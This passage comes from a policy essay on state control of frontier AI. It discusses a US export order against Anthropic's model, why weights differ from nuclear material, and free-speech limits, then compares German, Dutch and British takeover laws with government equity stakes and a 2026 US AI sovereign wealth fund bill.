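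Procedure was another weak point. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

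Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so there was little left for a judge to block.

The order certainly did not exert too little control, because within hours the government stopped a model used around the world. But it had no end date, Lutnick offered no compensation, and his final letter gave no criteria for reimposing the controls. The new filter also suggests that a less intrusive measure was available. Officials could have demanded the filter before they cut off access, although Anthropic needed time to build it and officials may have feared attacks in the meantime.

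### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Nuclear material suits public control because it is scarce and physical: inspectors can weigh it, guards can watch it, and a missing kilogram shows up in the accounts. Model weights are harder to track because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. They are also easy to carry. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fit on a single hard drive at one byte each.

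Open-weight models also limit what control of a closed model can achieve. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared K3 with leading closed models. The tests with 41 software flaws measured whether a model could achieve the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
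|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run code of the model's choice, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Full network attacks completed, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the table shows what those models can do rather than what customers ordinarily get. For now, restricting the best closed models keeps some dangerous capabilities out of reach. But K3 completed one full attack, and an order to an American lab cannot withdraw K3.

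*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that a government with a copy of a model's open weights can run the model without depending on the company that made it. A government that only needs a reliable model may therefore have no reason to seize one. Holding a copy does not help it keep a capability secret, however, because the weights are already public.

A rival can also rebuild a model without stealing it, and doing so takes less computing power over time. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving about every eight months, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 will take about an eighth as many two years later, well below the threshold in the 2025 rule. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall nearly as fast. A legal threshold for AI would therefore need regular revision or have to be based on what a model can do.

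The nuclear analogy works better for compute. A large data centre is visible, expensive and slow to build, like an enrichment plant, and an inspector can count the chips inside. The 1946 exemption for small research facilities is a useful precedent because it depended on whether a plant could produce a bomb within a reasonable time. A modern law could likewise cover only data centres able to train a dangerous model. But its controls would have to apply before training finished, because the finished weights could run elsewhere on far fewer chips.

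### Publication and free speech

Controls on weights also raise a free speech problem that controls on plutonium do not. American courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. The main test of the atomic secrecy rules came in 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist had relied on public documents and interviews. Six months later, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its case before any higher court decided whether "born secret" rules can bind a private writer.

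The outcome would probably be similar for weights. An injunction against one publisher is useless once another has released the file.

Courts have also considered export controls on software. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that a mathematician did not need a licence to publish encryption source code, because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm time limit and provided no adequate court review. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

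Weights are a harder case than source code because programmers can read code, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. The government could therefore argue that weights are a machine part. Researchers would reply that they study published weights to learn how models work, and that they can't do this from a description. I think the researchers' argument is stronger for a model released for study than for one released mainly as a product, but no court has settled the question.

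The free-speech objection matters less when a lab wants to keep its weights secret. A rule against exporting them then restricts a transfer the lab may never have wanted to make, and any speech claim is more likely to concern the model's answers. Legion made such a claim in its suit, arguing that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some sanctions powers. An order forbidding a lab to publish its weights would be much more vulnerable to the objections in *Bernstein*, so Congress would be wise to give officials a short deadline and the lab quick judicial review.

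## Takeover laws in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain

Germany, the Netherlands and Britain have each taken control of large companies in peacetime since 2022. The companies worked in gas trading, oil refining, steelmaking and basic chip manufacturing. All had Russian or Chinese owners, so the cases are a better guide to what a state can do to a foreign owner than to what it can do to a domestically owned AI lab.

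### Germany's trusteeships

Germany's Energy Security Act dates from 1975, after the first oil crisis. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, parliament added powers of trusteeship and expropriation. The government described expropriation in its bill as an "ultima ratio", or last resort.

Section 17, reproduced in TH Wildau's *Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung*, sets the conditions for trusteeship. The company or an affiliate must operate critical infrastructure in the energy sector. There must be a "concrete danger" that without a trusteeship the company will fail to perform its tasks in that sector, and the security of supply must be under threat. The economy ministry decides whether to order a trusteeship. An order lasts at most six months, but the ministry can extend it by up to six months at a time.

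The owners keep their shares, but a federal agency exercises their votes and can dismiss, appoint and instruct managers, as the law firm Oppenhoff (2022) explained. The company can challenge the order in the Federal Administrative Court.

Section 18 allows expropriation to keep the energy system working. Parliament later added two steps between trusteeship and expropriation, sections 17a and 17b (Bundestag research paper, 2026). Section 17a allows the state to change a company's capital. Section 17b lets it transfer the company's assets. The 2023 bill, also published by the Bundestag, allows this only if the transfer is necessary and the existing trusteeship is not enough. The statute therefore contains a necessity test that compares the transfer with a milder measure already in use.

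Gazprom Germania, the German arm of Russia's state gas company, went from trusteeship to state ownership in about seven months. At the end of March 2022 Gazprom gave up the company, and a little-known Russian owner ordered its liquidation. On 4 April the ministry made the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, its trustee. Section 17 did not exist yet, so the ministry relied on the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. *Neue Instrumente für die Versorgungssicherheit* (Faber and Schröder 2022) called Gazprom Germania fundamentally important to Germany's gas supply. In May Russia imposed sanctions on 31 energy companies, including Gazprom Germania.

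In June the ministry placed the trusteeship under section 17 and renamed the company SEFE, short for Securing Energy for Europe. A state bank lent it about €10 billion. In November the ministry used section 17a to cut the company's capital to zero and issue new shares to a federal holding company. This ended Gazprom's ownership, although the ministry never used section 18.

The trustee could replace managers and stop the liquidation, but the company also needed new capital, which the state did not want to provide while Gazprom still owned the shares. A frontier lab under trusteeship could face the same problem if private investors stopped financing its compute contracts, as in jhallard's scenario. A state that plans only for trusteeship may therefore end up owning the company within months.

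### The Rosneft ruling

In September 2022 the ministry placed two German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under the same trustee. The subsidiaries hold stakes in the PCK refinery at Schwedt, which was built to process Russian crude. Germany had by then decided to stop importing Russian crude by pipeline. The refinery secures the basic oil supply of north-eastern Germany and supplies Berlin's airport, according to the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's press release *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über deutsche Rosneft-Töchter ist rechtmäßig* (2023).

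Rosneft sued, complaining that the ministry had given it no hearing beforehand and that the measure was disproportionate, as DW's *German court upholds Russian Rosneft subsidiary takeover* (2023) reported. On 14 March 2023 the Federal Administrative Court dismissed the case. Its judgment, published by the legal database Omnilex (2023), held that section 17 is constitutional and gave the trigger a fairly exact meaning:

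- **The company's tasks** include preparing in good time for foreseeable changes in the market. A refinery that runs normally today can therefore fail the test if it has no realistic plan for replacing its crude.
- **A concrete danger** exists if the evidence would justify a reasonable official, judging at the time, in expecting a "not inconsiderable" drop in the company's contribution to supply. The drop must be sufficiently probable if events take their course.
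- **Without a trusteeship** expresses the requirement of necessity.

This test is stricter than asking whether the minister honestly saw a threat, because the official's view must be reasonable and based on evidence. But the threat need not prove real in hindsight, and a drop in supply well short of a collapse is enough. The ruling also reduces the risk that the state takes too little control, because the ministry can act before the refinery runs out of oil.

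When Rosneft challenged an extension, the court again asked for evidence, ordering the government in December 2023 to hand over unredacted parts of two reports on how the region would cope with less fuel from Schwedt, one of which examined deliveries by rail tank car (Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Vorlage geschwärzter Unterlagen; Verlängerung der Treuhandverwaltung* (2023)). Those reports bear directly on whether a milder measure would be enough. The ruling nonetheless left open many questions of constitutional, European and international law, according to Verfassungsblog's *Rosneft am Ende?* (2023).

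Despite the six-month limit, the ministry renewed the trusteeship until March 2026, three and a half years after it began. The repeated deadlines created uncertainty about the refinery, according to UNN's *EU to allow Berlin long-term control over Rosneft's German assets* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. They also gave Rosneft regular opportunities to make the government justify itself.

Germany dropped that time limit on 28 February 2026, when the government announced a new, indefinite trusteeship over the same companies under an amended Foreign Trade and Payments Act. Volksstimme's *Treuhandverwaltung für Rosneft Deutschland verlängert* explains that European Union sanctions adopted in July 2025 would otherwise have applied to EU subsidiaries of sanctioned Russian parents. A week before the announcement, the European Commission had cleared the trusteeship under merger rules, much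 as it would clear a purchase.

Rosneft still owns its shares, and UNN describes the structure as designed to avoid expropriation and lawsuits. Rosneft nevertheless sued over the indefinite trusteeship, but the case was on hold by late October 2026, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026). An owner who keeps title for years without voting rights or a date for regaining control is in a position close to the indirect expropriation that UNCTAD describes.

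### The Netherlands and Nexperia

The Dutch Goods Availability Act, which parliament passed in 1952 with war and similar emergencies in mind, lets a minister give binding orders to keep goods available. The economic affairs ministry first used it on 30 September 2025, when the minister, Vincent Karremans, applied it to Nexperia, a company based in Nijmegen that makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers need in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2018, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive.

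Karremans said he acted on signs of serious failings in how the company was run. He wanted to keep its products available in an emergency and its technical knowledge in Europe. The danger could therefore be distant, whereas Germany's test requires a probable drop in supply from a particular company. The order transferred no shares and let Nexperia continue normal production, but it gave the minister an unusually broad power to block or reverse the company's decisions. Wingtech said the order barred changes to assets, intellectual property, operations and staff for one year.

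American pressure makes the motive harder to assess. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that the United States had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024, and that American officials warned the Dutch that further measures were likely unless Zhang left. An American ban could have threatened Nexperia's supply, so a Dutch minister had good reason to care. But a security finding made under pressure from an ally deserves closer review, because the ally's interests may differ from those of the state issuing the order.

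At almost the same time, Nexperia's European managers went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. The chamber's test is whether there are good grounds to doubt that a company is properly managed, so it doesn't need to find a threat to national security. In October it suspended Zhang and put the votes attached to Wingtech's shares under independent administration. The result resembled a German trusteeship, except that a court ordered it at the company's request.

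China responded in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. This was serious because Nexperia sent most of the wafers it made in Europe to China to be cut up and packaged as finished chips. Honda halted production of some cars and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Nissan cut output at two factories.

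Beijing lifted the block after President Trump met President Xi at the end of October. On 19 November, 50 days after signing his order, Karremans suspended it as a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures remained in force and Wingtech did not regain its votes, although Jacobs's headline says the government had handed Nexperia back to its Chinese owner.

### What the chip shortage cost

Within weeks of Karremans invoking a law on the availability of goods, car factories were short of those goods. His order gave him authority over the head office in Nijmegen but no practical control over the packaging plant in China. Nexperia's headquarters said the Chinese unit ignored instructions from the Netherlands, while the Chinese unit complained that headquarters had stopped sending it wafers.

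The shortage does not prove that the order was a mistake, because nobody knows what Zhang would have done if Karremans had waited. The Enterprise Chamber also later found some support for the minister's concerns. On 11 February 2026 it ordered a formal investigation, though it had not yet found mismanagement. It cited indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation, restricted the powers of European managers and stopped keeping to agreements with the ministry.

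But the case casts doubt on whether the order was necessary. The court measures removed Zhang and froze Wingtech's votes within days, and they outlasted the order. Karremans could reply that he signed the order before the court acted and couldn't rely on a judge to act in time. A shorter order that only blocked moving assets and knowledge out of Europe might have been enough until the court acted. China might have retaliated anyway, since the court measures also took control away from a Chinese owner.

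Wingtech and Nexperia have since brought claims against each other in a dispute that spans two legal systems. In September 2026 Wingtech claimed 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and others for carrying out what it called discriminatory Dutch measures (China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026)). A Chinese court froze Nexperia assets worth $318 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reported that Nexperia sought $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain in China.

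On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber restricted Wingtech further and told it to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value during the year (Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)). The damages claims don't measure what the intervention cost, because both sides have an incentive to ask for too much.

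An AI data centre is less exposed than Nexperia to a sudden export block because its chips are already installed. The operator still needs spare parts, software updates and eventually new chips, mostly from American companies. A European government that seized an American-owned data centre would have to consider whether the US government might cut off those supplies. A necessity test limited to the threat at home would leave out this risk.

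### Britain's two steel laws

British Steel's works at Scunthorpe has the last two blast furnaces in the United Kingdom. Jingye, a Chinese company, bought British Steel in 2020 and warned in spring 2025 that it might close them. The government recalled Parliament from its Easter break and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day, Saturday 12 April 2025.

The Prime Minister had spoken of "economic and national security", but the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* set a different test, as American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025) notes. The Business Secretary could direct how a steel company used its assets if they had gone out of use or might do so, and if he considered it in the public interest that their use should continue or resume. The Act's official explanatory notes (2025) join these conditions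 with "or", which would let a minister direct a healthy steelworks on public interest grounds alone. American Legal Blogger's article treats both conditions as required, which is the better reading because explanatory notes don't form part of an Act.

The Act left ownership unchanged but let officials issue directions and, if necessary, do the work themselves by buying supplies, making contracts and appointing officers. It set no end date. *In the absence of a clear plan to improve an industry* (Redwood, 2025) called it a "constitutional revolution". Redwood is a former Conservative MP who opposes nationalisation, but his complaint about speed is fair, because Parliament had one day to examine a law that let a minister override a company's owners and managers.

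The directions kept the furnaces burning at public expense while Jingye remained the legal owner. By May 2026 the government had provided £484 million in working capital, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership* (2026) cites a National Audit Office estimate of about £1.3 million a day. At that rate, the £70 million Jingye paid for the whole company in 2020 would cover about eight weeks.

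After talks with Jingye failed, the government introduced a second bill in May 2026. The minister in the House of Lords said the bill drew heavily on the Banking Act 2009, which Parliament passed to deal with failing banks (Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*). The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act became law on 15 July, and regulations signed the same day put British Steel into public ownership on 16 July (Logistics Manager's *British Steel brought into public ownership*, 2026).

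The fullest account of the bill is Senedd's *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2026), written for the Welsh parliament. The Secretary of State may transfer a steel company's shares or property if he or she "considers it necessary" in the public interest. The test depends on the minister's own view, so it is less strict than the word "necessary" suggests. The public interest includes defence and national security, critical infrastructure and support for the economy, but is "not limited to" them. A minister could therefore nationalise a steelworks to save jobs without making a security finding.

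Members of both chambers tried to tighten this. According to UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*, amendments tabled in the Lords would have changed "includes (but is not limited to)" to "means". UK Parliament also lists a proposal for an independent assessment of the public interest before any transfer. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*, the Commons rejected a fixed sunset clause and voted down an advisory committee by 251 to 65.

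Hansard's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026) records the changes that ministers did accept. The transfer powers expire after two years unless Parliament extends them, by no more than two years at a time. The minister must also consider the likely costs before acting. The opposition's business spokesman, Andrew Griffith, still complained of a "blank cheque", after the Lords had rejected a limit of £2.5 billion over three years. The expiry applies only to new transfers, so British Steel does not return to Jingye when the powers lapse.

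The Act also deals with practical obstacles that older seizure laws mostly ignored. It lets the government:

- remove directors and senior managers
- stop suppliers and lenders from ending contracts because of the takeover
- require the company's former group to continue providing services at a reasonable price
- take assets from connected companies if this is necessary in the public interest
- ask a court to deal with transactions that harmed the business before the transfer.

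The government used its power to transfer property rather than shares, as the title of the British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations shows (UK Parliament, *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026*, 2026). A property transfer lets the state choose which assets, contracts and debts to take. An independent valuer will decide whether Jingye receives any compensation. In July, *UK government nationalizes British Steel to safeguard domestic steelmaking* (Tükenmez, 2026) reported that the government expected to make the compensation rules in the autumn.

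Britain tried a milder measure before nationalising, but over 15 months it became expensive and left the company's future unsettled. A necessity test should therefore include whether a milder measure can work for as long as the threat is likely to last, without presuming that it will be cheaper.

### The National Security and Investment Act

Britain's main security law for companies, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, covers AI but applies only when someone acquires control. For a company, this usually means that a buyer's share of the capital or votes rises above 25%, 50% or 75%, or that the buyer gains material influence over its policy. AI and data infrastructure are among 17 sectors in which buyers of large enough stakes must notify the government before completing the deal.

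The minister may call in a deal for assessment if they reasonably suspect that it has created, or may create, a risk to national security. The assessment normally takes up to 75 working days, after which the minister can approve the deal, attach conditions, block it or unwind it. A final order must be "necessary and proportionate" to the risk. The minister can use the order to appoint someone to run or supervise the business. The order has no fixed end date, but the minister must keep it under review.

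In November 2022, the government used the Act to order Nexperia to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory that Nexperia had taken over in July 2021. Nexperia sold the factory to the American company Vishay, and the government never owned it.

The Act also applies to acquisitions of assets, including information with economic value, such as trade secrets, source code and algorithms. Model weights fit this description well, though the list does not name them. If a British lab licensed a foreign company to run its weights, the minister could probably call in the transaction.

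The Act gives the government no general power over a lab already under British ownership. If the founders keep their shares and refuse to sell the armed forces a model, the Act does not apply, however great the danger, because nobody has acquired anything. The Act also does not cover foreign acquisitions completed before 12 November 2020, such as Google's purchase of the London lab DeepMind in 2014.

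### The same laws applied to a data centre

Suppose again that a ministry needs a private AI data centre for 90 days after a cyberattack, and the operator refuses. In Germany, section 17 wouldn't apply because the operator isn't in the energy sector. An operator with a large power station might qualify, but only a danger to the energy supply would count. German rules on critical infrastructure already cover large data centres in a separate IT sector, so parliament could extend section 17 with a short amendment. The amendment would have to specify which service the operator must be at risk of failing to provide. The loss of hospital records or payment systems would fit the German test much better than the loss of a lead in AI.

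lexmea's *Energiesicherungsgesetz* shows that sections 17 and 18 will take their definition from a new critical infrastructure law once the government issues the necessary regulation, and that the old wording applies until then. Even under the new definition, a ministry could not use section 17 against an ordinary data centre unless the link to the energy sector were removed.

The Dutch minister could argue that chips and servers are goods under the Goods Availability Act, but the Act fits computing time and model weights poorly because computing time is a service and weights are information. The Nexperia order covered intellectual property and staff, which suggests that the ministry reads the Act broadly, but a careful government would ask parliament to name computing services and weights in the law. The Enterprise Chamber can already act against a Dutch AI company in any sector, and a public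 prosecutor can ask it for an inquiry in the public interest. However, the chamber examines whether a company is well run, so it would have trouble justifying an order that forces a company to serve a ministry for 90 days.

Britain would need a new statute, because its general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, allows only temporary regulations. Parliament could copy the steel law and replace "steel undertaking" with a definition of compute. This would partly solve the problem of split ownership, because the power over connected companies could cover a subsidiary that owned the operator's chips, but not an independent landlord or a cloud company that only did business with the operator. Taking over weights stored abroad would be difficult, because foreign courts may not recognise the transfer.

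If Parliament changed only the sector the law covers, the open-ended public interest test would also apply to AI. A minister could then take over a lab to support the local economy. To limit the power to security, Parliament would have to replace that test as well as the definition.

| Law | Who decides | Could it reach an AI data centre operator now? | What would need to change |
|---|---|---|---|
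| German Energy Security Act, sections 17 and 18 | Federal government, led by the economy ministry | No, unless the operator also runs critical energy infrastructure and the energy supply is in danger | Add the IT sector and name the services to protect |
| German Foreign Trade and Payments Act, as used for Rosneft in 2026 | Federal government | Perhaps, if EU sanctions cover its foreign parent | Add a separate ground for owners who are not under sanctions |
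| Dutch Goods Availability Act 1952 | Minister | Arguably for chips and servers; doubtful for computing time and weights | Add computing services and weights |
| Dutch company-court procedure | Enterprise Chamber | Yes, if there are good grounds to doubt the management of a Dutch company | Nothing for mismanagement; it is not designed for compulsory supply |
| British Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | Secretary of State | No; the 2026 law replaced it | A new Act would be needed |
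| British Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 | Secretary of State | No | Replace the steel definition and narrow the public interest test |
| British National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Secretary of State | Yes, if someone acquires control of the operator or its assets | Remove the need for an acquisition, which would turn it into a different kind of law |

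## Government shareholdings and golden shares

A government with no power to take over an AI company can still become one of its owners. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* calls that number unprecedented. The headline overstates the number of stakes owned, because 22 of the 41 deals were still at the announcement stage, according to the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, which describes the list behind the count. The US government has not taken a stake in a frontier lab, but politicians and OpenAI proposed one in 2026.

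### What a shareholding gives the state

An ordinary share carries a claim on profits and a vote. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive, so a state with more than half the votes can normally choose who runs the company. With 10% it can't, although managers may still listen carefully to a shareholder that also regulates them. A board seat gives the state one vote on the board and access to confidential plans. A golden share gives it a veto over named decisions and may carry no right to profits.

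The legal test depends on how the state gets the shares. If the owner sells freely, officials need authority to spend the money and hold the shares, but they don't need national security grounds. If the company agrees because officials could otherwise harm it, its consent carries less legal weight, and a court may have to decide whether the state had any right to ask for the shares. If the owner refuses, the state needs a statute, such as the German provision used to replace Gazprom's shares in its German subsidiary with new ones.

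| Company | What the state obtained | How it obtained it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atos (France) | The whole advanced computing business | Negotiated purchase | Contract of sale |
| ByteDance (China) | 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary and one of three board seats | Agreement with a company that needs regulators' approval | Policy on control of the media |
| Intel (US) | About 10% and warrants | Agreement after the president attacked the chief executive | Funding programmes for chips |
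| MP Materials (US) | About 15%, through convertible preferred stock, and a warrant | Negotiated investment | Never clearly stated |
| U.S. Steel (US) | A golden share and one board seat | Condition of a foreign takeover | Security review of foreign investment |

The French purchase is the simplest. In July 2025 Atos, an IT company with heavy debts, agreed to sell its supercomputer business to the state for up to €410 million. France gets a working business with its factories, contracts and staff. Because Atos wanted to sell, nobody had to show that a milder measure would fail.

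China's "special management shares" are small in economic terms. The Communist Party proposed them in 2013 for state media companies, and officials later extended the idea to private internet platforms. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops AI models, accepted a state-backed investor in a Chinese subsidiary in 2021. The main purpose of these shares was to control what the public reads and watches, which is a much broader aim than defence.

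### Intel and U.S. Steel

In August 2025 President Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that the government would take a stake in Intel. According to CBS News, Trump said he had suggested the stake to Tan and that Tan had agreed.

Intel already expected most of the money. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) gives a total of $8.87 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion had been promised under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for national security. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares at an average of about $20.47, below the market price. The government also received warrants, or rights to buy more shares at a fixed price. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its contract chip-making business falls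 below 51%, so they discourage Intel from selling its factories.

The US government received voting shares in Intel and promised to vote as the company's board recommends, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the shares would be non-voting, according to Fortune (2025). Intel called the stake passive, with no board seat and no right to information. However, the promise doesn't apply to votes that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government, which could include a vote on a shareholder proposal to stop defence work.

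Intel also warned investors that a court, Congress or the executive might later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". The filing identifies the programmes that supplied the money but cites no provision that lets the Commerce Department demand shares in return.

The legal basis for the U.S. Steel golden share is clearer. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, wanted to buy U.S. Steel, and a government committee reviews foreign takeovers for security risks. In June 2025 Trump allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a security agreement, which, as the law firm Weil explains, required the golden share. Another law firm, Cravath, describes a single share that the government cannot sell and that brings no economic benefit. Spotlight PA (2025) and S&P Global list decisions that need the consent of Trump or officials:

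- moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh or changing the company's name
- moving production or jobs abroad, or reincorporating there
- closing factories
- reducing or delaying $14 billion of planned investment
- making major changes to where the company gets its raw materials and steel, with some exceptions.

Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes a clause in the charter that names Trump personally. Under any other president, PublicSource reports, the powers pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. This distinction is hard to justify on security grounds, because the threat from a closed steelworks is the same whoever is president.

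The company had announced that the share would let the government appoint one independent director. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), Trump chose David Shapiro, a serving Commerce Department lawyer, for the seat. He also delegated his veto powers to a Commerce undersecretary.

A golden share could work well against some threats to an AI company. The state could block the transfer of model weights abroad, their public release or the sale of the lab to a foreign buyer, while the owners ran everything else. A golden share would be much less useful for securing supply, since a veto cannot make a lab build a model. The route used for U.S. Steel also requires a foreign investor, so it would not cover a purely American lab. A deal would come before the committee if a foreign company bought control of a lab or, in some cases, a smaller stake with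 access to sensitive technology.

### The Pentagon's missing statute

The Pentagon usually negotiates its stakes in companies, but it still needs legal authority to buy shares with public money. In *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026), a September Lawfare article, Harvard law student Benjamin Press concludes that it probably lacks that authority. He examines stakes in several suppliers, including MP Materials, which produces rare earth magnets, and the missile business of L3Harris, in which the stake is $1 billion.

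Press begins with how the government itself seemed to view its authority to take equity stakes. Early in Trump's second term, the White House budget office asked Congress to give the Pentagon this authority. Congress did not include it in the defence bill, but the Pentagon began buying stakes in mid-2025. At a Senate hearing, an assistant secretary could not say when the department would explain its legal basis.

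Officials have pointed to two laws. One is Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president "make provision" for purchases and for developing production. The Pentagon could argue that raising capital is a "service" it may buy, or that acquiring shares is one way to develop production. Press replies that "make provision" originally referred to contracts, and that the Act's lapsed requisition title would have been largely unnecessary if Title III already let the government acquire interests in companies. The president must also make findings, notify Congress and get its approval for spending above $50 million, unless he waives these requirements. Press found no sign that Trump had met or waived them.

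The other law is the Pentagon's Industrial Base Fund. In 2025 Congress gave it more than $8 billion, partly for "investments" in minerals and rocket motors, and buying shares is a form of investment. This is the Pentagon's better argument, but in December 2025 Congress amended the fund's statute to list the permitted forms of payment and left out equity. Press accepts that another contracting power might support the deals, so he concludes only that the Pentagon has not shown a clear basis for them.

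Getting the question before a judge is also hard. A company that receives the money has little reason to sue, and outsiders usually can't show a legal injury of their own. Press thinks a competitor could challenge a contract because the Pentagon had a financial interest in the winner. No court has considered such a claim.

Section 1051 of the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would let the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital buy stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, according to the Cato Institute. It would therefore not authorise the Pentagon to buy into a frontier AI lab. Section 1053 would require the department to show congressional committees the unredacted terms of its earlier investments within 30 days.

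### The AIG case

The difficulty of suing is clearest in the litigation over AIG, an insurance company that nearly collapsed in September 2008. The Federal Circuit described the rescue in *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017). AIG needed more than $75 billion within days. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered an $85 billion loan under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allows emergency lending, and demanded 79.9% of the company among its terms. AIG's directors disliked the terms but thought bankruptcy would be worse, and all but one voted to accept.

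AIG repaid the loan, plus about $6.7 billion in interest and fees. The government later sold its shares for a gain of at least $17.6 billion. Starr, a large shareholder, sued for more than $20 billion on behalf of itself and other shareholders.

In 2015, the Court of Federal Claims ruled that section 13(3) permitted a loan with interest but did not permit the government to take equity. It held that the acquisition was an "illegal exaction", meaning that the government had obtained property without legal authority. But the court awarded the shareholders nothing because it reasoned that AIG's shares would have been worth zero without the loan, so they had gained from the deal.

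In 2017 the Federal Circuit threw out even the finding of illegality, holding that the claim over the shares belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. AIG's board had already refused to sue. The appeal court never decided whether the government could lawfully demand equity, and in March 2018 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States* records.

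The case is therefore not binding authority that such a stake is illegal. It also suggests that investors in an AI lab may have no claim of their own if the lab's board agrees to hand over shares and then chooses not to sue, to stay on good terms with the government. A lab that fought the demand would have a stronger case. If it was financially healthy before officials threatened it, it would also have a better argument for compensation than AIG's shareholders had. A lab that needed a rescue would face the same reply they did.

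### The AI proposals of 2026

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in newly issued stock, that would give the Treasury 50% of each company's equity. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, halving every existing owner's percentage. Because the rule applies to each class of share, founders with extra votes could not use them to outvote the state. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would owe the Treasury an equal number.

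With half the votes, the state could block shareholder decisions but not pass them alone. But a company that underpaid would owe enough shares to bring the state's holding to 60%.

The bill's tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing hardware or advanced robotics. The definition of AI services covers models trained with at least 10^25 operations. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, so the bill would break up the largest cloud companies as well as give the state a share in them.

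The Sanders AI sovereign wealth fund bill uses gross receipts only to decide which companies must pay the tax, and those companies would pay by issuing shares, which takes no cash. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* misreads the bill when it says the tax falls on gross receipts and takes away money that unprofitable labs need to reinvest. The real financial objection is that investors would pay less for shares if every new one came with another for the government.

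None of the bill's findings mentions national security, though a representative of "public safety or national security interests" would hold one of seven seats on the commission that runs the fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, also quotes him as saying that Americans must be able to slow AI down. This is a safety argument of a kind, but the bill does not require anyone to find that a company poses a threat. Like the atomic law of 1946, it covers a whole category, so officials could not single out a lab they disliked. But the 1946 law covered plutonium, which is dangerous whoever owns it, while the bill's threshold of $200 million in revenue is a poor measure of danger.

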